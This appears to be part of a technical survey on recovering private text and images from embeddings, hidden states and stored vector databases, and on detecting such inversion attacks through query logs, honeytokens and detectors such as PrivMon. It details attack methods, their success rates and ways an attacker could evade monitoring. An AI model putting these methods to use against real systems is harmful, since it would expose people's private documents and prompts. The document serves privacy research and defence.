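An attacker has to train vec2text separately for each encoder. According to Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, this takes 5 million text-embedding pairs, with one encoder query for each. Their attack, ZSInvert, needs no inverter trained for the target encoder. It starts with an ordinary language model and the prompt "tell me a story". The model proposes likely next words, the encoder embeds each extended text, and the attack keeps the texts whose embeddings are closest to the target. The result usually matches the original text's subject but not its wording. ZSInvert then repeats the search, prompting the language model for a sentence similar to the best one so far.

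A correction model takes the candidates from these searches and predicts the original wording. Its input contains no embeddings, so an attacker can train it once and use it against any encoder. Trained on candidates from only one encoder, Contriever, it raised token F1 on GTR embeddings from 32 to 54.

On 32-token passages, ZSInvert reached a token F1 between 50 and 60 for four encoders, well below vec2text. It recovers the gist better than the wording. In a test on embeddings of emails from the energy company Enron, run without the correction model, GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of the reconstructions revealed at least some information about the original, which is a lenient criterion. Still, one garbled reconstruction clearly congratulated someone on a promotion to MD, which was the subject of the email. Passage length affected ZSInvert's token F1 less than it affected vec2text's exact matches.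 For Contriever, token F1 stayed between 48 and 53 for passages of 16 to 128 tokens.

ZSInvert avoids vec2text's 5 million training queries, but it makes many more queries for each text. For each new token, it extends 30 partial texts with 30 candidate tokens each and embeds all 900 results. A 32-token text therefore takes about 28,000 queries per search, and the initial search plus nine refinements take about 280,000. vec2text makes its training queries only once, and each later text needs one query per correction, or somewhat more with beam search. By this estimate, ZSInvert makes fewer queries in total only if the attacker wants to recover fewer than about 18 texts.

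*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) recovers text from an embedding without querying the encoder during the attack. The attacker needs the encoder only beforehand, to embed 2 million training texts. The attack uses a diffusion model for text, which fills in masked tokens instead of removing noise. It starts with 32 masked positions, predicts tokens for all of them at once, and refines them over eight passes. The target embedding guides the model by setting the scale and offset of each layer's activations.

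Xiao's method gives up some accuracy. Xiao reports that the model predicts 76% to 81% of tokens correctly for three encoders, but these figures come from the training data, so they are weak evidence of its accuracy on new texts. The best exact-match rate was 13.1%. In a test on one sentence translated into ten languages, the best average cosine similarity for each encoder was between 0.59 and 0.72, whereas vec2text reached 0.99 in its own tests. Xiao attributes the lower accuracy to a lack of feedback, since the model never checks whether its text has the right embedding.

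Two other attacks reduce the need for training pairs. ALGEN (2025) trains a text generator for the attacker's own encoder, then uses about 1,000 samples to learn a linear map from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's. Zero2Text (2026) needs no pairs in advance and learns a similar map while it queries the victim's encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares the known reconstruction attacks and finds that all need either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings.

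### Prompts from transmitted activations

Large language models often need more memory than one graphics card has, so on platforms such as PETALS, volunteers pool their hardware. Each runs a few consecutive layers and passes the hidden states to the next participant. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) considers a participant who acts as a passive attacker, recording the hidden states they receive. Because these platforms run open models, the attacker can download the other participants' layers and carry out the whole inversion offline.

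The attack first relaxes the problem. It replaces the unknown tokens with free vectors v, one for each position, and uses gradient descent to minimise

‖F(v) − A‖² + λ Σᵢ minₜ ‖vᵢ − E(t)‖²

F is the layers before the attacker, A is the recorded hidden states, and E(t) is the token vector of token t. The first term is the feature distance used in image attacks. The second term replaces the image prior and pulls each free vector towards the nearest real token. In the three-token example, v = 2 and v = 4 both fit the captured number, but the second term is 1 at v = 2 and 0 at v = 4.

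An older relaxation method gave every token in the vocabulary a weight at each position and optimised the weights. Qu and colleagues proved that this makes the gradients tiny. The method recovered only 0.4% of tokens when inverting four layers of Llama-7B and none when inverting eight.

The attack then turns the vectors back into tokens, from left to right. In these models, the hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the attacker can recover the tokens one at a time. At each position, the attack takes the ten tokens nearest to the optimised vector and adds ten that a smaller language model predicts are likely to come next. It runs each candidate through the layers and keeps the one whose hidden state best matches the recorded one. The language model's predictions help with punctuation and words such as "of", whose token vectors are easy to confuse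 with others.

On airline reviews, the attack recovered 93.2% of tokens through 16 of Llama-65B's 80 layers, 88.4% through 60, and 87.5% through 64. The best earlier method recovered 22.8% through 60 layers. The attack needed both the second term and the candidate check to reach 88.4% at 60 layers. Its accuracy there was 38.5% with neither, 54.9% with only the second term, and 65.1% with only the check.

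High token accuracy doesn't guarantee that the sensitive parts are recovered correctly. Through 64 layers, the attack fully recovered 65.5% of names and other key terms, which often span several tokens. In one review, it turned flight JP650 into "pp250" and 28 August into 8 August, then reproduced the rest almost word for word.

Fine-tuning the model privately did little to protect the prompt. Users often customise an open model with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An attacker who knew only the original weights and their own share of the extra ones could estimate the rest while recovering the prompt. On Guanaco-65B, a LoRA-tuned version of Llama, this attack recovered 85.4% of tokens through 60 layers.

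### Deep layers and long prompts

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng et al., 2025) studies the same leak and also considers leaks to outside auditors, who read a model's hidden states to look for errors or misuse. It presents two optimisation attacks for attackers who have the model's weights. Embedding Recovery (ER) freely adjusts input vectors until they produce matching hidden states, then picks the nearest token at each position. It fails in deeper layers because the gradients explode, reaching about 10¹² by layer 8. Token Basis Selection (TBS) represents each input vector as a mixture of fixed basis vectors, taken from a standard decomposition of the token embedding table. It optimises only the mixing weights, which are bounded, and this keeps the gradients at a workable size.

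They tested both on 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens, using the 32-layer Llama-2-7B:

| Attack | Layer | Exact match | Token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ER | 2 | 53% | 88 |
| ER | 8 | 6% | 88 |
| TBS | 8 | 48% | 83 |
| TBS | 16 | 32% | 69 |
| TBS | 24 | 27% | 75 |
| TBS | 32 | 4% | 56 |

Recovery was therefore worse at the last layer, but it didn't decline steadily with depth. TBS also worked on long prompts, recovering a 4,112-token medical prompt from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B with an F1 of 86.9. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, it reached an F1 of 88 on mental-health prompts, but took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory as on a small model.

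TBS recovered none of the long prompts from Llama-3-8B exactly, but many of its errors were near misses. In one prompt, it returned "boyfriend" instead of "friend", although the correct token was the third nearest to the optimised vector. TBS picks the nearest token without running the alternatives through the model. A candidate check like Qu and colleagues' would probably have caught this error.

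Attackers without the weights can use a generation-based attack. They send their own prompts to the target model, collect the hidden states, and train a second model to translate them back into text. On short prompts similar to its training data, this attack had an exact-match rate of 61%. For long prompts, Dong and colleagues trained it on fewer than 10,000 general examples. Against Llama-3.3-70B, it reached an F1 of 91 on mental-health prompts but only 60 on coding prompts, which were less like the training data. This attack can drop whole sentences, whereas TBS inserts stray words.

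A black-box attacker can also identify the public model the target came from and train a local copy to imitate the target. Running TBS on such a copy recovered mental-health prompts with an F1 of at most 43. Hiding the weights therefore weakened this attack considerably but was much less effective against the translation model. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes a related black-box attack that recovered a passage about a music video nearly completely, with errors in capitalization and word endings.

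### What depth protects

Deep layers of an image classifier discard details of the photograph. Language models behave differently because their inputs are discrete. The one-feature layer from the first worked example computes x1 + x2, so it can't distinguish (3, 1) from (1, 3). If the second weight is changed to √2 and the inputs must be whole numbers, the outputs become about 4.41 and 5.24. No two different pairs of whole numbers give the same output, even though the layer still reduces two numbers to one.

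*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves a similar result for standard decoder-only language models, the type behind most chatbots. With probability one over the random initial weights, any two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token, and ordinary training preserves this. Because the hidden state is a very smooth function of the weights, the weights that make two prompts' hidden states coincide are either all possible weights or a set of zero volume. Finding one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states rules out the first case. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in real models and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' hidden states grew with depth, from 0.001 after the first layer to 0.62 after the last.

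The SIPIT attack recovers text one token at a time by trying candidates until one reproduces the hidden state, using gradients to decide which to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. It also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On Mistral-7B, it tried about 60 of the 32,000 possible tokens at each position. Recovering text from the last layer took only slightly longer than from the first.

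Depth mostly protects against attackers whose search is imprecise. It cut TBS's exact-match rate from 48% to 4%, but it lowered Qu and colleagues' token accuracy by only a few points and didn't stop SIPIT. The evidence for perfect recovery is narrower than the theorem because it comes from short prompts and nearly exact hidden states. SIPIT tolerates an error of up to half the distance between the closest candidates, and larger errors could make it pick the wrong token. It also needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position. In principle, the last token's state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave inverting it efficiently to future work.

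An attacker with the weights can also tell whether the recovery worked. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, inverted the last layer of GPT-2 with a method that optimises a free vector and commits to a token only at the end. Its exact-match rate on ten-token prompts was 66.9%, rising to 97.5% with twice as many steps and five times as many candidates. Common function words caused most of the failures. Once the method picked a wrong token, the mismatch with the recorded states jumped, and it ended about ten orders of magnitude higher than in a correct recovery. SIPIT performed better on the same 100 prompts, with 100% exact matches at 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 18 to 31 seconds for the free-vector method.

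Servers often keep similar information after processing a prompt. The key-value cache stores vectors for each earlier token so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites research showing that a provider can recover the prompt from a single layer of this cache.

### Where the queries go

Attacks on embeddings need the encoder at some stage, but the encoder and the stolen vectors are often in different places. If a company embeds its documents with OpenAI's service and stores the vectors elsewhere, the attacker sends vec2text's queries to OpenAI from their own account, and the company's database receives none. If the encoder is open, like GTR-base, the attacker can run every query on a private copy. As with images, attacks on hidden states need no queries when the weights are public. The generation-based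 attack can finish its queries before the victim sends a prompt.

| Attack | Queries before the attack | Queries for each text | Where they can run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vec2text | 5 million | One per correction, more with beam search | Encoder's provider, or own copy if open |
| ZSInvert | None to the target encoder | About 280,000 for 32 tokens | Encoder's provider, or own copy if open |
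| Masked diffusion | 2 million | None | Encoder's provider, or own copy if open |
| Qu and colleagues | None | None | Own copy |
| ER and TBS | None | None | Own copy |
| Generation-based attack | Fewer than 10,000 in the long-prompt test | None | Target service, or own copy if open |
| SIPIT | None | None | Own copy |

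## What can a defender observe while an inversion takes place?

In many of the attacks described so far, the attacker already has the features and inverts them on another computer, sending nothing to the victim's system during the inversion. It can be proved that no detector can recognise this kind of attack. Detection is possible only if the attacker also does something that changes what the defender sees, such as sending queries, copying a database or using the stolen information.

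### The limit on any detector

Let V be everything the defender sees, including queries, replies, timings and logs. V varies from day to day even without an attack, so it has a probability distribution. Call this distribution P₀ when there is no attack and P₁ when there is one. The total variation distance between the two is

TV = the largest value of | P₁(A) − P₀(A) | over all sets A of possible views

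A detector raises an alarm for some set of views, A, and not for the others. Its true positive rate is therefore P₁(A) and its false positive rate is P₀(A). The difference between them can't exceed the largest such difference, so

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV

A detector that makes some decisions at random is an average of such sets, so the limit applies to it too. The inequality is a standard result in hypothesis testing. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses it to limit what a privacy attacker, rather than a defender, can infer.

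The inequality also implies that the AUC is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. The curve of true against false positive rates can rise at most TV above the diagonal and can't go above 1, so the area above it includes a right triangle with legs of length 1 − TV.

Suppose a service classifies each hour of an account's traffic as low, medium or high:

| Traffic in the hour | Without an attack | With an attack |
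| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 70% | 50% |
| Medium | 20% | 20% |
| High | 10% | 30% |

The total variation distance is 0.2. Flagging every high-traffic hour catches 30% of attack hours and flags 10% of benign ones, and the difference between these rates equals the limit. The AUC can't exceed 0.68, and the best detector for this table reaches 0.62. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the inequality allows a true positive rate of up to 20.1%, but the best detector would catch only 0.3% of attack hours. The limit can therefore be far above what any detector can achieve at the low false positive rates that a busy service needs.

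Watching for longer helps if an attack changes the distribution of what the defender observes, even slightly, but not if the distribution stays the same. If the hours are independent and the service flags accounts with at least five high-traffic hours in a day, it catches 89% of attackers and flags 8.5% of ordinary users.

Suppose a phone sends the features of 200 photographs in a day to a server run by a passive attacker. The server returns the correct labels at the usual speed and saves a copy of the features. That night, the operator starts inverting them with DRAG, the guided diffusion attack, which takes about 33 minutes per picture, or 110 hours for all 200. Everything the phone observed that day happened before the first inversion began, so it does not depend on what the operator did later. P₁ and P₀ are therefore identical, and TV is zero. At every threshold, the detector flags the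 same share of attack days as benign days, so its AUC is 0.5.

The operator can prepare for this without collecting photographs. *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks* (2021) describes an early attack that trains its inversion networks on a small set of synthetic images.

The result depends on what V contains. If the attacker is one employee of the company that runs the server, the company may see that someone copied a file or kept a graphics card busy all night, but the phone's owner can't see either. Saving the features might also delay the replies slightly, but many services store their traffic for ordinary reasons, so a delay would be weak evidence of an attack.

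### Steps that can leave a trace

Besides running the inversion, most attackers need to obtain the features, often need to train an inversion model, and usually want to use the result. Each of these steps can be visible to someone, though often not to the person whose data is at risk.

| Step | Who could see it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries that collect training pairs | Whoever runs the copy of the model that the attacker queries | Usually before the attacker has the victim's features |
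| Iterative probing | Whoever runs the copy of the model that the attacker queries | During the inversion |
| Departures from a training protocol | The client, if the server misbehaves, or the server, if a client does | During training |
| Bulk reads of stored embeddings | The database's owner or hosting company | During the theft, usually before the inversion |
| Use of the reconstructions | Whoever controls the account, address or model where the information turns up | After the inversion |

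Collecting training pairs can take a lot of traffic. Elaasar and Lopes trained their text attacks on about 8.8 million web passages, holding out 1% for validation. For Mistral's encoder, their program sent texts in batches of 100, so the training passages alone would take about 87,000 requests. Training the two models took about 61 hours. Mistral could therefore have seen one account embed millions of short passages within days, but a company loading its archive into a new search engine would produce much the same traffic.

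Attacks on image features may need far less data. FIA-Flow, a black-box attack by Ren and colleagues, trains on about 4,000 image-feature pairs or fewer. If the attacker collects these pairs through the victim's app, and the app computes the features locally, the app's maker might see the attacker only as an active user.

Iterative probing is easier to recognise because the queries converge on one text. ZSInvert, which searches for a text whose embedding matches the target, computes about 28,000 embeddings per round. Zhang and colleagues report that a round takes about 10 seconds on one graphics card, which works out to nearly 3,000 embeddings a second. An attacker with a private copy of the encoder can do this unseen, but one who depends on a commercial service has to send the queries through an account, where rate limits would probably slow the attack.

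Embedding services could look for signs of inversion in their logs. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend recording how many embedding requests an account sends and how varied they are. They also recommend flagging runs of queries whose successive embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.99, and requests for more numerical precision than the task needs. An attacker can stay below the service's limits, so the paper also suggests watching for accounts that repeatedly come close to their quota without exceeding it.

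These are sensible things to log, but the paper argues for monitoring in general and gives no detection rates for them. A writer who embeds each draft of a document would also produce a run of very similar vectors. Early in an attack, when the wording is still changing a lot, the similarity might stay below 0.99. Detectors that compare each query with earlier ones are meant to separate such cases.

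In shared training, an active attacker may have to send the other participants something abnormal. *DeGain* defends against clients who tamper with their local models to reconstruct other clients' data with a GAN. The server runs a trained classifier on each uploaded model and tries to identify the tampered ones before they affect the shared model. The attack recovers training data, so the method doesn't apply directly to feature inversion during ordinary use, when clients upload no models. In split learning, the attacker can be the server, and a client can check the gradients it receives, but it will find nothing abnormal if the server returns normal gradients and inverts the features privately.

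### Copied vector databases

Stored embeddings are an attractive target because one theft can expose years of documents. The thief doesn't have to intercept data as users send it, and can invert the vectors at any time after the theft.

The thief also may not need similar data to train on. Earlier attacks on vector databases relied on an auxiliary dataset, a collection of examples resembling the private ones. In *Uncovering Risks of Data-Free Feature Vector Inversion Attacks Against Vector Databases*, Qin, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead train the inversion network on synthetic examples, using the database's downstream classifier to help train the generator. Their technique also improves attacks that use an auxiliary dataset. An owner therefore can't assume that unusual private data is safe just because no public collection resembles it.

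The best moment to detect the theft is when someone reads the vectors. A useful access log would record the account, the number of records returned, and whether the reply included the vectors or only the matching documents. If a search application normally reads 10 nearby records at a time from a database of a million, a thief using stolen credentials to request the whole collection, with vectors, would be easy to spot. Backups, migrations and rebuilt indexes also read everything, but the owner usually knows when these should happen and which account should run them.

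A careful thief can copy the database in small pieces. At 10 records per query, copying a million records takes at least 100,000 queries, and more if the results overlap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend logging which user retrieved which document with which query, and suggest looking for unusually broad queries that seem designed to retrieve as many documents as possible. An attacker with many accounts and plenty of time could still make each account look normal.

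Many vector databases don't keep access logs by default. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026), which surveys vendors' documentation, lists access logs as standard in Pinecone and Weaviate, available but off by default in Qdrant and Milvus, and absent from Chroma. An owner can add logging around the database, but it must be in place before a theft to record it.

Even a complete log of database requests does not record direct reads of the index file, and a thief has to copy that file only once. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) considers a thief who is a database administrator, a cloud provider's employee or an outsider who finds an exposed backup. The operating system or storage service may keep its own record of file access, but the company that holds this record for a backup may not be the one that runs the database.

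The copied file can also contain records the owner thinks were deleted. Many vector databases use a graph in which each vector links to its near neighbours. Removing a vector would break those links, so the software usually marks it as deleted and hides it from searches instead. Chakraborttii and colleagues put 5,000 Wikipedia records into ChromaDB and deleted 500. Searches no longer returned the deleted records, but the researchers recovered all 500 vectors from the index file, with a cosine similarity above 0.999 to the originals.

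They then ran a public version of vec2text on deleted vectors, without training it on the relevant kind of text. From 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places. To check that these details came from the deleted vectors and not from similar records still in the database, the researchers also tested 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data. The attack recovered at least one name or place from 9 of them. This result is more convincing than their perfect recovery of age and gender from synthetic patient records, because age and gender have few possible values. On real intensive-care notes, the attack reproduced almost none of the original wording.

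An attacker may still steal deleted data by finding an old backup months later. An owner who monitors only the live database could not detect this theft.

An early alert can still limit the damage. ZSInvert takes about 90 seconds to invert a short passage, so inverting a million vectors would take one graphics card nearly three years. More cards or a faster method would shorten this, and an attacker could start with the vectors that seem most valuable. The owner can't take the copy back, but can change any passwords or keys in the documents before the attacker recovers them. Zhang and colleagues advise treating any leak of embeddings as a leak of the documents themselves, which would also mean warning the people described in those documents.

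### Decoy records

An owner who sees no sign of a theft in the access logs may still detect it when the thief uses the stolen data. A honeytoken is a fake record with no legitimate use, such as a password for an account that nobody owns. *PHANTOM* (2026) notes that honeytokens still work after data has left the system, because a stolen credential can trigger an alert when someone tries it.

The chance of an alert depends on how many decoys there are. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which studies AI agents that leak passwords and keys, gives a formula for an attacker who picks one credential at random:

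chance of detection = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here m is the number of real credentials, k is the number of decoys, and β is the chance that the monitoring misses a decoy. With 1,000 real credentials, 50 decoys and a 10% miss rate, one random attempt has a 4.3% chance of triggering an alert. If the attacker tries 50 different credentials, the chance of at least one alert rises to about 89%.

The formula assumes that the attacker can't tell decoys from real credentials. If the attacker can identify the real ones, for example because their accounts are visibly active, the chance of detection can fall to zero. *PHANTOM* also warns that decoys made from templates are easy to recognise, because they lack the naming habits and other details of a real organisation.

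A decoy can expose an inversion attack only if the thief reconstructs it accurately enough to use it, a problem that doesn't arise when the thief steals readable files. Random passwords and keys are poor decoys because one wrong character makes them useless, and a language model can't guess the missing parts from context. Names are more promising, but if the attack recovers them at the 25.5% rate that Chakraborttii and colleagues measured for biographies, a 4.3% chance of detection falls to about 1.1% per attempt. A fake customer with a common name and a simple, monitored email address would probably work better than a fake key, although none of these papers tests decoys against embedding inversion.

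The owner could also set an alert for anyone who reads a decoy from the database. False alarms are more likely here than with a decoy file that nobody should open, because an innocent query can retrieve a decoy whose embedding is close to its own. Placing decoys far from real documents reduces these false alarms but makes the decoys easier for a thief to filter out. Routine backups also read the decoys, so the accounts that run them would need an exception.

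A related method protects chatbots that look up documents before they answer (retrieval-augmented generation). *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) adds random, meaningless tokens to the retrieved passages. A normal answer should not contain these tokens, so their appearance in the output suggests that someone is making the chatbot copy its documents. This works while the service is running, but it cannot detect someone who reads the vectors directly, because that person never queries the chatbot and there is no output to check.

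### Statistical checks on stored vectors

Another proposal is to examine the vectors themselves for anything unusual. Wanger tested this against an insider who hides data in embeddings to smuggle it out through the database. Standard anomaly detectors, trained on clean vectors, caught many of the alterations but did no better than guessing on others. Wanger concludes that such checks are useful as a first filter but shouldn't be the main safeguard.

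These tests check for altered vectors, but a thief who only wants to invert the embeddings has no reason to alter them. Copying doesn't change the database, so if V consists of the stored vectors alone, it has the same distribution with and without the theft. Even the best possible statistical check then has an AUC of 0.5. Wanger also proposes signing each vector cryptographically so that the owner can detect any later change. This protects better against tampering, but a copied vector still has a valid signature.

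Statistical checks may still help indirectly, since an intruder who tampers with some records may have copied others. An alert about altered vectors is therefore a good reason to examine the access logs, but the lack of an alert is no evidence that the database is safe.

### Detection after the fact

The last opportunity to observe an inversion comes when the reconstructed data turns up somewhere else. The clearest example is model theft. Companies can identify a stolen network by its watermark, a hidden pattern they added to its behaviour, or by its fingerprint, a set of characteristic responses. *IPRemover*, presented in 2024, is an attack designed to defeat both. The thief inverts the network to produce data resembling its training set, then trains a new network from scratch on that data. The new network performs the same task without the original's watermark or fingerprint.

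Yu et al. (2025), in *Detecting Generative Model Inversion Attacks for Protecting Intellectual Property*, examine the suspected thief's training data instead. Their method, InverseDataInspector, extracts features from the data and from the victim's network, combines them, and trains a classifier to decide whether the data was inverted from that network. A positive result gives the owner evidence that the suspect copied the model.

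The researchers report that the classifier recognises inverted data well, including data from inversion methods it hadn't seen in training. Its performance on unseen methods matters in practice because an owner is unlikely to know which method a thief used.

InverseDataInspector is a forensic tool. The owner can't run it until they suspect a particular model and obtain its training data, which Yu et al. expect them to do through the courts. By then the thief has finished the inversion and trained the copy, so it is too late to refuse queries or suspend an account. A dishonest suspect might also hand over a different dataset. The owner would then first have to prove that the model was trained on something else.

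The limit on passive attacks doesn't apply to this method because the defender can also see the reconstructions, which can differ statistically from real photographs. A similar classifier might help show that a leaked photograph was reconstructed from someone's intermediate features. Yu et al. didn't test this, and their classifier is for data inverted from a model's weights, not the reconstruction of one user's input. A defender could also use such a classifier only if the attacker published the picture or let someone else find it, and an attacker who only wants to look at the picture may do neither.

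## Can inversion be recognised in the stream of queries?

Some attacks improve a guess in many small steps and send every version to the victim's model. Their queries resemble one another far more than ordinary users' queries do, and a detector can look for that similarity. This method works well against at least one attack that recovers training data. It is probably much less effective against most feature-inversion attacks, which send different kinds of queries or send none to any system the victim controls.

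### Comparing each query with earlier ones

The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. An attacker who can't see the classifier's weights can find an adversarial example by trial and error, repeatedly changing a picture a little and asking for its label. Recognising the finished picture on its own had proved very difficult, so Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for the series of queries used to make it. They called their detector stateful because it compares each query with earlier ones.

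The detector keeps a separate history for each account. For each new query, it finds the k most similar earlier queries from that account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account, and the attacker has to open another, perhaps with a new phone number or credit card. Chen and colleagues measure the strength of the defence by how many accounts an attack uses up.

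An attacker could easily evade a pixel comparison, because a small rotation changes most of the pixels. The researchers instead trained a network to give similar-looking pictures nearby vectors, and measured the distance between the vectors. They present this as a solution to the cost and privacy risk of storing whole pictures. But the history then consists of features computed from users' images, which are what a feature-inversion attacker wants to steal.

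They set the threshold so that a random stream of the classifier's own training pictures would trigger it 0.1% of the time. This assumes that ordinary users send unrelated pictures, which isn't true of someone who photographs the same plant from five angles. They also point out that their method can't detect attacks that send no queries, such as those that prepare the adversarial example on a substitute model.

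### How PrivMon works

Ko and colleagues applied the same idea to privacy attacks in PrivMon. It runs in front of a deployed image classifier and needs no changes to the classifier itself. Unlike the 2019 detector, it compares queries from all users together and keeps only the most recent ones, 5,000 in the main tests. For each query, it does the following:

1. Run the picture through AlexNet, an older image classifier, and take the activations as a vector.
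2. Convert the vector into a code of 2,048 bits. Each bit records which side of a randomly chosen plane the vector lies on.
3. Find the two most similar codes in the window and average their distances from the new one.
4. If the average is 350 or less, flag the query. The service can then refuse to answer or return a random label.

The conversion in step 2 is called locality-sensitive hashing. It works because a random plane through the origin separates two vectors only if it passes through the angle between them. The chance that both get the same bit is therefore

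1 − θ / 180

where θ is the angle in degrees. Two vectors 10 degrees apart agree on a bit with probability 0.94, and two vectors 60 degrees apart with probability 0.67. A single bit tells the detector little, but over 2,048 bits the first pair will differ in about 114 places and the second in about 683, give or take 10 or 20. Counting differing bits is also much faster than comparing long lists of numbers. If PrivMon's distance is this count, as its scale suggests, the threshold of 350 corresponds to an angle of about 31 degrees.

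Suppose the two nearest codes differ from the new query's code in 40 and 560 places. The average is 300, so PrivMon flags the query. One near-copy can therefore trigger an alarm even if the second-nearest picture is unrelated. If the codes differ in 300 and 600 places, the average is 450 and the query passes.

Hashing barely reduced accuracy. A version that compared the full vectors with all earlier queries had an AUC within 0.003 of PrivMon's in both model-inversion tests. The number of neighbours matters much more. Averaging over 50 neighbours to detect an attack that sends only 5 or 11 versions of each picture raised the false positive rate to 44–49%. Most of the 50 neighbours were probably unrelated pictures, so only a very loose threshold could catch the attack.

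### Detecting and blocking model inversion

Ko and colleagues tested PrivMon on BREP-MI, a model-inversion attack from 2022. Its target is a face-recognition model that returns only a name, with no confidence score. The attacker wants a representative face of one person in the training data and has a generator that turns latent codes into faces. As Zhou and colleagues explain, BREP-MI needs only these names, or labels, to find its way:

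1. Start from a generated face that the model labels as the target person.
2. Pick many latent codes on a small sphere around the current one, generate their faces and ask the model to label each.
3. If every face still gets the target's name, enlarge the sphere and repeat step 2.
4. If some faces get another name, move away from them and repeat step 2.

The search moves towards the middle of the region the model associates with the target, where faces should be most typical of that person. It took about 57,000 queries per person. PrivMon's use of AlexNet features makes sense here because a small change to a latent code can alter many pixels but barely change the face.

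The tests used 100 people from each of two face collections, FaceScrub and CelebA, as targets. The baselines were Blacklight, a detector built for adversarial examples, and a version of PrivMon that hashes pixels instead of features. A separate classifier was used to check whether each reconstruction showed the right person.

| Detector | AUC, FaceScrub | AUC, CelebA | Attack success, FaceScrub | Attack success, CelebA |
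| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 65% | 89% |
| Pixel hashing | 0.668 | 0.775 | 1% | 4% |
| Blacklight | 0.524 | 0.528 | 6% | 12% |
| PrivMon | 0.697 | 0.926 | 10% | 12% |

The paper's text attributes the 1% and 4% to Blacklight, but its results table lists them under pixel hashing. PrivMon's false positive rate was at most 0.1%, while pixel hashing flagged 8.6% of benign queries on FaceScrub.

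PrivMon was clearly the best at telling attack queries from benign ones, but it was no better than the others at stopping the attack. Blacklight's AUC was close to chance, yet it cut the attack's success rate from 89% to 12%. The two measures differ because AUC counts all 57,000 queries equally, while the blocking test assumes that the attacker gives up at the first refusal. BREP-MI starts with a small sphere, so its early queries are near-copies that even a pixel-based detector can recognise. As the sphere grows, the faces become less alike and harder to detect, but in the blocking test the attack has already ended by then.

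A detector can do well in such a test without being very accurate. If it independently catches each of the first 20 queries with probability one half, the chance of missing all 20 is about one in a million, so its performance on the other 57,000 hardly matters.

It is a little unclear how soon PrivMon first detects BREP-MI. Ko and colleagues write that it takes two queries, but their table lists 256 for CelebA and 258 for FaceScrub, with a 2 in brackets. The larger numbers may include the random faces the attacker tries while looking for a starting point. Either way, PrivMon raises the alarm within the first half percent of the attack.

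The fall in attack success therefore depends heavily on what happens after an alarm. A real attacker might continue from another account, wait for the window to clear or skip the most similar early queries. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which tests a different defence against label-only inversion, always returns a label so that the attack can't fail merely because the model gives no answer. PrivMon's blocking figures don't separate the effect of detecting the attack from that of withholding answers. AUC is a better guide to how well PrivMon recognises the attack, and its AUC of 0.697 on FaceScrub is modest.

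Ko and colleagues also argue that an attacker with a success rate near 10% learns nothing meaningful, and show a few failed reconstructions as evidence. But a 10% rate still means that a classifier recognised about 10 of the 100 people from their reconstructions. Some of these reconstructions may be starting faces that the model already labels as the target, but anyone among those 10 people would have reason to worry.

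The choice of threshold may also make the results look too good. The researchers tried values from 250 to 450 and chose 350 because it best balanced blocking and false alarms on the same kinds of attack that they report. An unfamiliar attack could produce queries whose average distance is just above the threshold.

### Video frames and false alarms

In another experiment, Ko and colleagues studied an attacker who uses video to find out whether a particular example was in the training data (membership inference). Models tend to label slightly altered versions of an example more consistently if they were trained on that example. This attacker sends similar frames from a video, instead of rotating or shifting one picture, and checks whether their labels agree. The attack was right 87% to 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

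PrivMon's AUC for detecting the frames was 0.83 on YouTubeFaces (face videos) and 0.93 on UCF101 (videos of people performing actions). Blacklight scored 0.75 and 0.70. The test used only 200 malicious and 200 benign images, because non-overlapping benign images were hard to find in video collections.

That choice makes the result hard to apply to a real camera. The result shows that PrivMon can tell similar frames from unrelated pictures, but ordinary users also send similar frames. A doorbell camera that submits a picture of the same empty porch every second sends a more repetitive stream than most attackers, and PrivMon's rule would flag nearly all of its queries. Blacklight avoids this problem by treating sequences of video frames as benign, but an attacker could then hide by imitating a camera.

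Ko and colleagues accept that PrivMon will reject honest queries when several users send similar pictures within one window, and expect this to be rare. It may be rare for a service that identifies garden birds, but a news photograph that thousands of people upload on the same day would cause many false alarms. Keeping a separate history for each account, as the 2019 detector does, would avoid this problem, but it would let an attacker spread similar queries across several accounts.

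Even without video, PrivMon's false positive rate at the same threshold varied with the data, from zero in some tests to 4.5% in one that used small images from 100 categories.

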